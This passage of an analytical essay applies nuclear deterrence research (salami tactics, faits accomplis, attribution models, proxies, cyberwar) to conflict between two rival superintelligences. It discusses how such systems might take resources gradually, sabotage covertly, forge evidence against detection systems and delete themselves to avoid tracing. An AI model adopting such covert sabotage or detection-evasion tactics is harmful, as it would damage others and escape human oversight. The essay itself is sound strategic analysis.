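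The Soviet Union met only the first requirement in the Berlin crises. Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin. American leaders agreed that they could not hold the city with conventional forces, so they threatened nuclear war. Khrushchev at first thought no Western leader would be foolish enough to fight such a war over Berlin. He changed his mind after a speech by President Kennedy in July 1961, dropped the ultimatum and built the Berlin Wall.

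In the Cuban crisis the United States had the local advantage. A Soviet general on the island put it at ten to one in conventional forces. One of the Pentagon's advisers calculated that at least 483 American nuclear weapons would survive an all-out Soviet attack. Bowen argues that Khrushchev's offers followed his fear of an invasion:

- On 26 October he thought one was imminent and offered to remove the Soviet missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.
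- On 27 October, when no attack had come, he asked for the removal of American missiles from Turkey as well.
- On 28 October he heard that American preparations were continuing and quickly accepted Kennedy's terms.

This sequence is good evidence that the threat of invasion mattered. But Kennedy also privately promised to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, so the result was partly a bargain. He feared that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviets would seize Berlin and leave him no response except nuclear weapons. The risk of escalation therefore put pressure on the stronger side too, as the brinkmanship explanation predicts.

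Bowen's first requirement is also easier to judge after a crisis than during it. A challenger that wins clearly had an effective option, but one that backs down may also have had one and not used it. Bowen calls the planned attack on Cuba only "somewhat limited", because it would have hit nuclear missile sites, but still counts it as meeting the requirement. India's success at Kargil and its failure in 2002 are easier to compare, because the nuclear balance hardly changed between the two crises. According to Bowen, Indian forces could not carry out limited attacks across the Line of Control in 2002, and invading Pakistan itself would have meant a long war.

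Near-perfect deterrence would always meet the second requirement, so whether one superintelligence could coerce the other would depend on the first requirement. Bowen expects even a well-armed state to succeed rarely, because the limits that prevent escalation also make it harder to win. A rival that knows this can concentrate on making quick victories impossible.

### Land war and sea war

Central Europe stayed quiet even after both superpowers had secure nuclear forces, although Snyder's contemporaries feared the Soviet army there. In *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, Hiim and Tunsjø (2025) conclude that a limited war between the United States and China in maritime East Asia is more likely than a land war was in Cold War Europe, and they attribute much of the difference to geography.

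*The Geography of a U.S.-China War* explains why leaders in both Cold War blocs doubted that they could keep a war in Central Europe limited. The region was small and crowded, with military targets close to cities. A war there would have moved fast and killed huge numbers of people, and neither side could easily have told an attack on battlefield forces from one on strategic forces. Research from the early 1980s suggested that NATO would have had to use hundreds of nuclear weapons to stop a significant share of the Soviet Union's 20,000 tanks, and that a million or more people would have died. Losing Western Europe would also have been a disaster for the United States, so its promise to fight for the region was believable.

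A war over Taiwan would be easier to contain, because the two sides could confine the fighting to the island and the sea and air around it. American stakes are lower than they were in Europe, and the United States keeps no trip-wire force on Taiwan, so China's leaders might hope that the United States would stay out, or at least fight cautiously. Hiim and Tunsjø think limited nuclear use is more likely there too, because a few accurate weapons aimed at ships or isolated bases could affect the outcome without destroying cities.

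Tunsjø's earlier essay *Another Long Peace?* predicted that this rivalry at sea would make the two powers less likely to get involved in proxy wars in other regions. If he is right, proxy wars are not an inevitable result of secure deterrence, and rivals may fight directly where they think they can do so safely.

Hiim and Tunsjø rely on the red-line explanation, since the war they describe begins because leaders expect to keep it small. Their account of Europe is persuasive, but it also shows that secure arsenals were not enough to make limited war attractive, because leaders did not believe that a war in Central Europe would stay limited.

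The case for East Asia is a forecast, because the United States and China have not fought each other since both acquired nuclear weapons. Hiim and Tunsjø add that war is not inevitable there, because crossing the Taiwan Strait would be very hard for China's forces and the United States can help Taiwan make it harder. The contrast between land and sea is also too simple as a general rule. The Sino-Soviet and Kargil wars were both fought on land, but on a remote river border and in nearly empty mountains. It probably matters more whether the disputed area is far from what each side most needs to protect.

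### From governments to superintelligences

These studies show that rivals with nuclear weapons still threaten each other and sometimes fight. They do not establish that such conflict increases as the rivals' ability to retaliate becomes more secure. Kroenig and Trager's draft offers some evidence that it does, but the course of the Cold War after 1962 is evidence against it.

None of the rivalries approached near-perfect stability. During the Cuban missile crisis, the crew of a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of books that question how much nuclear weapons changed world politics, suggests that fear of inadvertent escalation helps to keep nuclear states from fighting major wars, and concludes that war will probably remain unlikely where that fear lasts. Near-perfect stability would remove most of the fear, so past restraint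 is a poor guide to how superintelligences would behave under such stability.

The estimated rates of conflict should not apply to superintelligences at all. They come from states with neighbours, trade and elections, and Kroenig and Trager had to adjust for such factors even when comparing governments. Bailo and Goldsmith object to using pairs like Botswana and Costa Rica to predict what India and Pakistan would do. Their objection applies much more strongly to using India and Pakistan to predict what two superintelligences would do.

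The reasoning about limits may carry over better, because it depends on what each side can do and what it stands to lose. If each superintelligence used the same data centres for ordinary work and for retaliation, an attack on any of them could look like the start of all-out war, as an attack in Central Europe might have during the Cold War. If each kept separate data centres for retaliation, they could fight over the others with much less risk of escalation.

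## Salami tactics and faits accomplis

The third premise of the argument for applying the paradox to superintelligences is that some hostile acts gain something but do not merit all-out retaliation. A single such act causes only a minor loss. The premise matters much more if these acts add up, because a patient rival could then gradually take what it could never take all at once.

### Slices, seizures, probes and competition

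Using salami tactics means taking a large prize in steps, each too small to be worth a major response. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, gives the example of a child told by a parent not to go in the water. The child dips its feet, then stands up, then wades, and the parent never sees a clear breach of the rule.

Salami tactics work because commitments are vague about exactly what would trigger a response. Governments sometimes leave them vague on purpose. The Eisenhower administration announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast, depending on whether the attack looked like the start of an assault on Taiwan. More often, commitments are vague because nobody can define every breach in advance. No state goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so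 every commitment has a threshold below which it isn't enforced, and that threshold is usually unclear.

Suppose A wants a valley that B holds. It could try to gain ground there in several ways:

- **Salami tactics:** A moves the border fence ten metres every spring.
- **Fait accompli:** A's troops occupy the whole valley overnight, and B must either accept the loss or escalate.
- **Probe:** A sends a patrol across the border and calls it lost if B objects. If B says nothing, the next patrol is larger.
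- **Ordinary competition:** A's companies outbid B's for the valley's land and timber. B may lose just as much, but A has crossed no line that B undertook to defend.

A probe that meets no resistance can become the first slice in salami tactics, and each slice is usually a small fait accompli. A fait accompli can also happen in a single act. The defence website War on the Rocks gives the example of the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalising the Suez Canal in 1956. Another article on the site argues that a Russian conquest of the Baltic states or a Chinese conquest of Taiwan would be a different kind of operation and should not be called a fait accompli, because states have very rarely conquered whole countries since the Second World War. Between superintelligences, premise 3 would not cover a seizure that threatened the victim's survival.

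### What states have seized

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes a crisis between states as a contest between a challenger that tries to take something unilaterally and an adversary that tries to prevent this. In this account, the challenger looks for gaps in its opponent's red lines and may never need to intimidate its opponent. Political scientists have usually described crises as contests of resolve, in which the side with the more credible threats makes gains.

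In a 2017 article, Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 and concluded that states had overwhelmingly used this method rather than coercion to conquer land, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). War on the Rocks reports that he also found military faits accomplis more successful than coercive threats at acquiring territory.

Dan Altman's 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Before 1945, states that attempted conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). The two totals can't be used to calculate a success rate, because they cover different periods and the earlier one counts seizures while the later one counts attempts.

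Premise 3 would lead us to expect this pattern, but the pattern does not show that secure deterrence caused it, because the data begin before nuclear weapons existed and cover many kinds of states. Altman also finds that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, so even a small seizure could provoke a large response. He traces many of the seizures to concern for image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers, which may have no counterpart in a superintelligence.

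### Fifty slices

Suppose B holds a prize worth 100, and A takes it in 50 slices worth 2 each. B loses 5 each time it responds. Even if a response recovers the slice, B has lost 5 to save 2, so it does better to let the slice go. The same calculation applies to every slice, so B loses the whole prize through 50 decisions that were each sensible. Responding every time would be worse, because B would lose 250 to keep a prize worth 100.

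B's mistake is to consider only the value of the current slice. If one response would end the campaign, B loses 5 by responding but keeps 100. B may still do better to wait and see whether A takes a second slice. Suppose A does so with probability *q*. If B waits, it loses the first slice, worth 2, and with probability *q* loses another 5 by responding to the second. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore 2 + 5*q*, which is less than the 5 it would lose by responding now if *q* is below 60 per cent.

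Waiting is more dangerous if each slice makes A stronger, so that a later response costs more or becomes impossible.

| Cost of responding to the second slice | B should respond to the first if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 30% |
| B can no longer respond | About 3% |

In the last row B loses the remaining 98 if A goes on, so waiting costs 2 + 98*q*.

The first slice may reveal how large *q* is. *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (2017) models a government that fears what its adversary will do later. It finds conditions under which even a very minor transgression tests for future belligerence, which makes a threat of war over it credible. In the example, suppose most possible rivals want only one slice and a few want the whole prize. If everyone expects B to ignore the first slice, both kinds of rival take it, and B learns almost nothing. If everyone expects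 B to respond, a rival that wants only one slice stays away, because a gain of 2 isn't worth provoking a response. Only a rival prepared to fight for the whole prize still takes the slice, so *q* is then close to 1 and responding is B's best choice.

B's fear of A's intentions makes B's threat believable. If B could read A's aims accurately, it would not need the test, because it would know from the start whether A wanted one slice or fifty. A could then safely take one slice if that was all it wanted.

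Deterrence can also fail if B's response would only punish A and not stop it. Both sides know that B will not answer the fiftieth slice, since it would have nothing left to protect. B therefore can't deter the fiftieth slice by answering the forty-ninth, so it has no reason to answer the forty-ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier slice. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox, after a chain of shops that faces a new competitor in one town after another. The usual solution, from 1982, is that conceding once damages the defender's reputation for resolve and invites more challenges. This works only if challengers are unsure how resolute the defender is, so it would fail between two superintelligences that understood each other completely.

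Even among states, conceding to one challenge does not always invite more. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, shows that a state with limited resources and several challenges may have to yield in one place to keep enough strength to deter in others. Levine and Ohanian, in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a small attack that may precede a larger one, and their cases include Hitler's Germany and Hamas. Letting the small attack pass is not a sign of weakness in one of their equilibria, though it is in another, but only because deterrence fails there.

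### Slices that shift power

Territory, money and computing capacity are worth having, and they also help their owner win the next dispute. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this with two states dividing territory, without nuclear weapons or AI. In each period one state takes some territory, and the other either accepts the loss or goes to all-out war, which eliminates the loser. A state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held before the latest seizure. Both states know all of this.

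Fearon finds that war does not occur as long as a small transfer of territory changes the odds only slightly. The taker always chooses a slice just small enough that the victim would rather accept it than fight. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the size of each slice is

*c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is the victim's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one.

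If the whole territory yields 1 a year, war does damage worth 2 to the victim, and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2 × 0.01, or 2 per cent of the territory. A state that starts with half then has everything after 25 years. If war did twice as much damage to the victim, the slices would be twice as large. If both states were more patient, with δ at 0.95, each slice would shrink to 0.5 per cent and the process would take 100 years, because the victim would care more about the weakness that each concession brings.

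A rival can therefore take more without provoking a war when that war would be more terrible. This resembles Snyder's paradox, but the wars Fearon models have a winner, while an all-out war between two sides with second-strike capability would not.

How far the slicing goes depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning a war. If a small gain in territory greatly improves that chance, whichever state starts ahead eventually eliminates the other, or very nearly. If the effect is weak, the slicing stops at a stable division. Suppose each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning. If δ is 0.9 and fighting subtracts 2 from the victim's payoff, the taker stops at 90 per cent of the territory, because the victim has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war and so little territory left that it would fight rather than lose more. If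 fighting subtracts only 0.5, the taker stops at 60 per cent.

If a superintelligence could securely retaliate and devastate its rival even with a tenth of the resources, gaining resources would probably do little to improve the rival's prospects in an all-out war. Salami tactics could leave the victim poor without destroying it.

Fearon's result fails when a concession can shift power suddenly. A state that gains territory across a river or a mountain range may become much stronger at once. Because it can't commit itself not to exploit the advantage, the other state may fight to stop it from crossing. Powell (2006) finds the same commitment problem behind preventive wars, and gives the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 as an example of bargaining over something that affects future power.

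For superintelligences, the equivalent of the river would be the final gain that let A disarm B. Premise 3 excludes acts that threaten the victim's second-strike capability, but a series of acts that it allows could together threaten that capability. If A took B's computing capacity one building at a time, each loss might not matter by itself, but B might need a certain minimum to keep its retaliatory forces hidden or working. B would have good reason to fight before it fell below that minimum. If it didn't know what the minimum was, it might fight much earlier, over a loss that A considered trivial.

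### Threats in small doses

A rival can also make gradual gains by demanding payment. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, model an aggressor that would lose by going to war. They write about countries but think the model also fits blackmailers and employers. If the aggressor can only choose between peace and all-out war, it extracts nothing, because the victim knows the aggressor will never carry out the threat. If the aggressor can take a visible step that has a small probability of leading to war, it can extract nearly everything the victim would pay to avoid war.

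Suppose war would leave each side worse off by 100 a year for ever, and A demands 2 a year. A's threat is credible only if A would rather take a step that risks war than lose the income when B stops paying. If the step has a probability *p* of causing war, A expects to lose 100*p* and keep 2(1 − *p*), so the step is worth taking if *p* is below about 2 per cent. B pays because it knows that A would otherwise repeat the step until the payments resumed.

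The model does not show that this will happen, because it also has an equilibrium in which B never pays and A never punishes B. According to Gleditsch's review of a book by the political scientist Reiter, there are also essentially no historical cases in which a state successfully coerced another through brinkmanship. In any case, A would not have the risky step available if stability were nearly perfect.

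A could still inflict harm in small doses, which Schwarz and Sonin show works in the same way. Their example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who threatened to reveal Louis XV's secret correspondence, including plans to invade Britain. The French court at first ignored him because publishing the letters would have ruined him too. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with a few fragments and hints about the rest. France let him stay in London and paid him an allowance.

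By the same reasoning, a defender also needs small harms that it can threaten and keep inflicting. Schwarz and Sonin note that a blackmailer who can do harm only a fixed number of times gets nothing, for much the same reason that B cannot deter the last of 50 slices.

### Replies that fit the theft

In the 50-slice example, each slice is worth 2 to B, but B loses 5 by responding. Superintelligences might be able to close this gap. Exact monitoring would let B notice every slice, however small, and finely graded responses would let it choose one that loses it less. If B could recover each slice while losing only 1, it would gain by resisting every time, and it would not need to guess at A's intentions or protect a reputation.

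A binding automatic reply could deter A even if B would lose more from the reply than the slice is worth. Suppose each slice is worth 2 to A, and B has set up a reply that it cannot call off. For every slice A takes, the reply makes A lose 3 and B lose 5. A would end up 1 worse off with each slice, so it takes none, and B never loses the 5.

States already use graded replies to faits accomplis. In 1945 France occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, hoping to annex it. According to Schelling, trying to expel the French forces would have split the Allies, so President Truman instead told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the valley, and the army withdrew.

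Governments have found automatic replies harder to arrange. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling doubted that the United States could rely on such threats, because an adversary would expect it to reconsider at the last moment. He thought milder threats were more credible. In his example, a tank is too drastic a threat to be credible against rioters, so the army protects it with a mildly electrified bumper, which works without anyone having to decide to hurt people. A superintelligence may be better than a government at committing itself to an automatic reply, if its rival can verify the commitment.

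Automatic systems could also turn a small theft into a large conflict if both sides have them and each system treats the other's replies as new attacks. If each reply does 1.5 times as much harm as the act it answers, a slice worth 2 brings a reply of 3, then one of 4.5, and the tenth reply does more than 100 of harm. The exchange would die away if each reply did less harm than the act it answered, but a punishment smaller than the gain doesn't deter. The rivals would need an understanding in advance that a proportionate reply is not itself an offence.

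Graded replies also work better against slices than against sudden seizures. If A takes the whole prize in one step, a proportionate punishment would have to inflict a loss of more than 100, and B might find it hard to do that much damage without appearing to begin an all-out war. In slides that NSI (2018) published, Altman argues that a threat can be credible against an open assault without being credible against a fait accompli. He thinks trip wires are often the best remedy and cites West Berlin as a precedent.

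### Gains without borders

A reply can match the theft only if both sides agree that there has been one. Borders make this fairly easy for territory, but a superintelligence might gain power in ways that no boundary covers. If A doubles its computing capacity by building data centres on its own land, it may become much stronger without taking anything from B. If A mines an asteroid that nobody owns, or persuades a neutral government to depend on its services, B might see a slice being taken where A sees ordinary competition. An automatic reply would then look to A like an unprovoked attack. B could station automated guards as a trip wire around the resources it cares about, but Altman warns that deploying a trip wire can be a provocation, and even a fait accompli itself.

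States have caused crises by misjudging how much a rival would tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time before 1962, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit. He also suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response.

Announcing an exact threshold prevents this kind of mistake, but a rival then knows how much it can take without a response. If B responds only to slices worth 3 or more, A can take 2.9 at a time and have the whole prize in 35 steps. B could lower the threshold, but only to the smallest slice it can detect. If that is 0.1, A needs about 1,000 steps, which a patient machine may accept.

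B does much better if it counts A's total gains. If it replies once the gains since an agreed date reach 3, A stops just short of that, and B keeps at least 97 of its 100. This would defeat salami tactics almost completely, provided B never reset the count. States often reset it, because an act that nobody challenges becomes a precedent. A superintelligence with exact records would have less reason to do so, but rivals competing over computing capacity or influence would first have to agree on what to count.

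Schelling's remedy for unclear commitments was an occasional booby trap placed at random. Suppose B retaliates against any slice with a probability of 15 per cent, and A loses 20 when it does. A's expected loss from retaliation is then 3, which is more than it gains from a slice worth 2, and no slice is small enough to be certainly safe. The retaliation must stay well below anything A might mistake for an all-out attack, or it would bring back the danger that near-perfect stability is supposed to exclude. B must also be sure that A took the slice.

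## Deniable attacks and proxies

A victim can punish salami tactics only if it knows who took the slice. In the example of the automatic reply, A gained 2 from each slice and lost 3 to the punishment. If B can trace the theft to A only 60 per cent of the time, A's average loss falls to 1.8, which is less than its gain, so stealing is again worthwhile for A. B could restore the average loss to 3 by raising the punishment to 5, but it would then do more damage whenever it punished the wrong party.

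Open attacks avoid all-out retaliation, as premise 3 requires, by being small. A deniable attack can be somewhat larger, because a victim that isn't sure who attacked may not retaliate when it otherwise would have. But the worse the harm, the less certain the victim needs to be before it retaliates, so deniability doesn't protect attacks of every size.

### Secret, denied and delegated attacks

After a secret attack, the victim may not know who was responsible, or even that anyone attacked. The computer worm Stuxnet made centrifuges fail at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year. As Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky recount in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic sabotage. European researchers eventually discovered the worm.

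In other cases the victim can trace the attack but the attacker denies responsibility. When soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in March 2014, Russia at first denied involvement. More evidence is of limited use to a victim that already knows who attacked it. The victim has to decide whether to challenge the denial or use it as an excuse for doing nothing.

A proxy fights or sabotages on behalf of a sponsor, as militants have done for Pakistan in Kashmir. The victim may know who carried out the attack but be unable to prove that the sponsor ordered it.

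Deniability is more useful for doing damage than for taking things. If A's troops occupy B's valley, B knows who sent them. Deniability also helps little in extracting concessions, since a rival making a demand usually has to identify itself. The Chevalier d'Eon, for example, could not have collected his allowance anonymously. *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) calls the attribution problem exaggerated, which seems right for coercion. The problem is more serious for espionage and sabotage, where the attacker benefits even if the victim never learns who it was.

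### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

Soviet pilots fought American pilots in the Korean War. The United States detected them and said nothing. According to Lawfare, the fighting stayed secret until the United States declassified a wave of intelligence documents half a century later. In an interview published as E-International Relations' *Austin Carson*, the political scientist Austin Carson says both sides hid the fighting because they feared escalation.

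Carson argues in *Secret Wars* that a shared interest in limiting a war can lead adversaries to conceal the interventions they detect. A public that doesn't know about an intervention can't demand revenge for it, a point the Hudson Institute's review of the book puts first. By staying silent, each side also signals to the other that it wants to keep the war limited. Carson's earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), makes the case about Korea and treats secrecy as a way to create lasting limits. Pakistan's denial of India's 2016 raid had a similar effect.

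Carson studies the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Leaders in these wars sometimes concealed an enemy's involvement, which would be hard to explain if they cared only about winning. But we can't tell from these cases how often secrecy prevented a larger war.

The same secrecy can also encourage intervention. Covert help is usually less effective than open help, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* notes, so a government that chooses it accepts a lower chance of success in return for a lower risk of escalation. Secrecy makes the war safer when it replaces open intervention, but it adds a participant when the government would otherwise have stayed out. By premise 4, a safer way to intervene should draw in some governments that would have stayed out.

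Superintelligences may have less reason to collude in this way. One that answered to no public would not need to protect itself from public anger, and it could tell its rival directly that it wanted limits. It might still keep quiet about an attack it had left unanswered, so that other potential challengers didn't find out. If the superintelligences worked for governments, Carson's reasoning would apply to the governments much as it does now.

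### Who gets the blame

The model by Baliga and colleagues concerns several potential attackers and one defender that can't be sure who attacked. They have states and cyberattacks mainly in mind, and their model has three steps:

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity, and it decides whether to attack.
2. The defender sees evidence. This may be a false alarm, may miss a real attack, or may point to the wrong culprit.
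3. The defender decides whom to punish, if anyone. It gains from punishing the attacker and loses from punishing an innocent party.

The defender considers each suspect's past behaviour as well as the evidence. Leaving out false alarms, the probability that suspect *i* is guilty is

*p*ᵢπᵢ / (sum of *p*ⱼπⱼ over all suspects)

where *p* is how often a suspect attacks when it has the opportunity, and π is how often an attack by that suspect produces the evidence in question. Two suspects who fit the evidence equally well are therefore not equally suspect if one of them attacks more often.

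Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack D. D notices every attack. The evidence points to the real attacker 80 per cent of the time and to each of the others 10 per cent of the time. D gains 0.25 from punishing the attacker and loses 0.75 from punishing anyone else, so it retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. A punished suspect loses 1. For each opportunity, the gain from attacking is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

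At first, each of the three suspects expects punishment after 80 per cent of its attacks, so it attacks only when the gain is above 0.8, which happens at one opportunity in five. When the evidence points to B, D is 80 per cent sure that B is guilty, so D retaliates.

Then A's gains rise above 1, and it attacks at every opportunity even though D usually punishes it. More of the evidence against B now comes from attacks by A. If B and C attacked only as often as before, D would be only 57 per cent sure of B's guilt and would not respond, so B and C attack more often. If they attacked at every opportunity, D would be 80 per cent sure again and would retaliate, so they settle at the rate that makes D exactly 75 per cent sure.

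| | B and C attack | D's confidence when evidence points to B | D retaliates against B on that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A behaves like the others | 20% of opportunities | 80% | Always |
| A always attacks, B and C haven't adjusted | 20% | 57% | Never |
| A always attacks, B and C have adjusted | 60% | 75% | Half the time |

B and C attack three times as often, although their motives and the quality of the evidence have not changed. Attacks on D rise from 20 to 73 per cent of all opportunities. A's change alone would have raised them to only 47 per cent.

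Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can't deter suspects one at a time, because if it concentrates on the worst offender, the others can attack and let suspicion fall on that offender. They therefore criticise the United States for focusing its 2018 strategy on China and Russia.

An attacker can also imitate another suspect. In the model, the best suspects to imitate are aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify, because evidence against them is especially convincing. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because it had previously hacked Sony Pictures.

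### When better evidence backfires

Baliga and colleagues find two cases in which a defender does not gain from better evidence, one of which requires only a single suspect. Suppose the United States receives alarms that trace back to North Korean servers. An alarm follows 75 per cent of attacks, but also occurs 25 per cent of the time when there has been no attack. The United States retaliates if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Under these assumptions, North Korea attacks at 25 per cent of its opportunities.

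American analysts now discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it after a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, they are certain that North Korea attacked, and the United States always retaliates. An alarm without the code is now more likely to be false, so the chance that the United States retaliates after such an alarm falls from two-thirds to one-third. Certain retaliation after a quarter of attacks is not enough to deter North Korea, which now attacks at 33 per cent of its opportunities.

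The other exception arises when a defender detects more attacks but can't tell who made them. In a made-up case, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it was missing, but they look like Saudi ones. When an attack looks Saudi, Iran can no longer be confident that it is, so it stops retaliating for those attacks. Saudi Arabia then attacks more, which makes the evidence against Israel less convincing too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack at every opportunity.

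Deterrence improves if the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks that it can trace to the culprit. It even improves if the defender stops noticing attacks that it would have blamed on someone else. These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. A secret improvement in detection can't embolden attackers, but it doesn't deter them either until the defender uses it.

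The model also points to a problem with the graded replies that might defeat salami tactics. Adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence in the model, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use the milder weapon because a mistake would do less harm, and attackers will expect this. Graded replies are therefore safest where the attacker is obvious. Where it isn't, a defender may do better to commit in advance to a rule for how it will respond to each kind of evidence. Under the best such rule, no attacker attacks more often than it would without the commitment, even though the rule may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

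Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender is willing to punish an attacker it has identified. In the slicing example, B sometimes preferred to let the theft go even when it knew the thief. Attribution would not help B then, so the model probably understates how much an attacker can get away with. The model also leaves out escalation, which might make D more cautious about retaliating and its attackers more cautious about provoking it.

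### The paradox in cyberspace

Nuclear states attack each other's computers far more often than they attack each other's territory. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, see this as a sign that deterrence is working. When a threat blocks one kind of attack, a challenger tries to "design around" it with another. Fear of nuclear retaliation limits how severe cyberattacks become, because a catastrophic attack on a country's power grid might provoke it. Governments have not established clear warnings against less severe attacks, and probing and theft go on constantly. Lindsay and Gartzke also cover the subject in a chapter, *Coercion through Cyberspace: The Stability–Instability Paradox Revisited*.

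The available data fit the idea of an upper limit. A Cato Institute paper on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 found few aggressive attacks that aimed at a decisive effect. It also found that attacks neither provoked nor deterred further attacks. But the same pattern could arise if computers were a poor means of winning wars, or if most intruders wanted information rather than destruction. The data also omit undiscovered attacks. To support Snyder's claim specifically, researchers would have to show that rivals with secure nuclear forces attack each other's networks more than similar rivals without them. Stuxnet, the most famous case, doesn't test this claim because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

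Healey and Jervis (2020) think cyberattacks can ease tensions in relatively peaceful times by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone, but may start or worsen the fighting in a crisis. A superintelligence that relied on such attacks to ease tensions would therefore need to recognise when they had stopped being safe.

Some secret attacks threaten the stability that makes other secret attacks tolerable. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) considers operations against the computers and communications that control nuclear weapons. An attacker that disables part of an enemy's arsenal can't announce its success, because the enemy would repair the damage, so the enemy still believes that its deterrent works. In a crisis neither side backs down, because the enemy thinks the attacker can't risk war and the attacker knows that the enemy's arsenal is damaged. Premise 3 excludes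 such attacks, but the victim can't punish a violation that it hasn't noticed.

### Would superintelligence help the attacker or the investigator?

All this evidence concerns human investigators and attackers. A superintelligence would be better at both investigating and attacking, but it is unclear which would improve more.

The argument that a superintelligence could identify its attacker starts with the small number of suspects. If only two superintelligences existed and one suffered an attack that no human organisation could have carried out, it would know that the other was responsible without any forensic evidence. The victim could also keep enormous records and examine them again ten years later, so the attacker would have to avoid leaving traces that any future method could reveal. An attacker that cares about the long term and expects its rival's methods to improve should therefore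 consider that secrecy may only delay its punishment. And a superintelligence that doesn't need to persuade a court, an ally or a parliament can act on evidence that it couldn't publish.

However, an attacker that understands its victim's detection methods can tailor forged evidence to them. It can build a copy of the victim's detection system and practise against it until an attack gets through. Small improvements in forgery could have large effects. In the three-suspect example, suppose all three suspects behaved alike and forgery reduced the accuracy of the evidence from 80 to 70 per cent. D would never be 75 per cent sure which suspect was responsible, so all three would attack at every opportunity. An AI agent can also delete itself, removing a source of evidence that a captured human agent can provide. India learned a good deal about the Mumbai attack from a captured gunman.

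Superintelligence would probably make attackers easier to identify but attacks harder to detect. When only two parties could have carried out an attack, planting false evidence about who did it is nearly useless. An attacker would do better to make its sabotage look like bad luck, as Stuxnet did, or like the work of a much weaker group. It could lower the yield of B's factories by 1 per cent, or introduce errors into B's research that B would blame on its own methods. B might never find out, but such attacks have to stay within the range of ordinary failure, which limits how much damage they can do at once.

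An attacker can use an AI that belongs to someone else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against other organisations. Identifying the model would have pointed investigators towards an American company. But because Anthropic ran the model, it could see what the group had asked Claude to do. If a rival ran its own model on its own computers, no outside company would see those requests.

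In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) propose that developers of civilian AI embed watermarks (hidden signatures) in their models' weights, and that they monitor and report uses related to conflict. A watermark could show where a model came from but not who was using it, and a thief could use a watermarked model to frame its developer.

### Proxies that are machines

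A sponsor has to choose how tightly to control its proxy. With tight control, the proxy does what the sponsor wants, but evidence of the orders may come to light. The sponsor can plausibly disown the attack if it loosens control, but the proxy may then go further than intended.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect AI to make wars between states' proxies harder to contain. They argue that no Cold War proxy conflict grew into open war between the great powers because leaders managed the conflicts carefully, not because the risk was low. Leaders could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. The loose link between sponsor and proxy also gave leaders room to hold back. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions could reduce both that room and the sponsor's deniability.

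Kempkey and colleagues model direct escalation by multiplying the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that the conflict then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. The risk may be most sensitive to the last factor. If the great powers calm 99 out of 100 dangerous conflicts, calming only 98 would double the risk. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate these numbers, and they stress that they are judging the direction of a change, not its size.

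A superintelligence could in principle use a proxy that follows its instructions exactly, which would remove the danger of the proxy going too far. But the sponsor's denials would then be less believable, since nobody would expect such a proxy to act without permission. A sponsor that wanted deniability might therefore deliberately choose a less reliable proxy.

### When the malfunction is real

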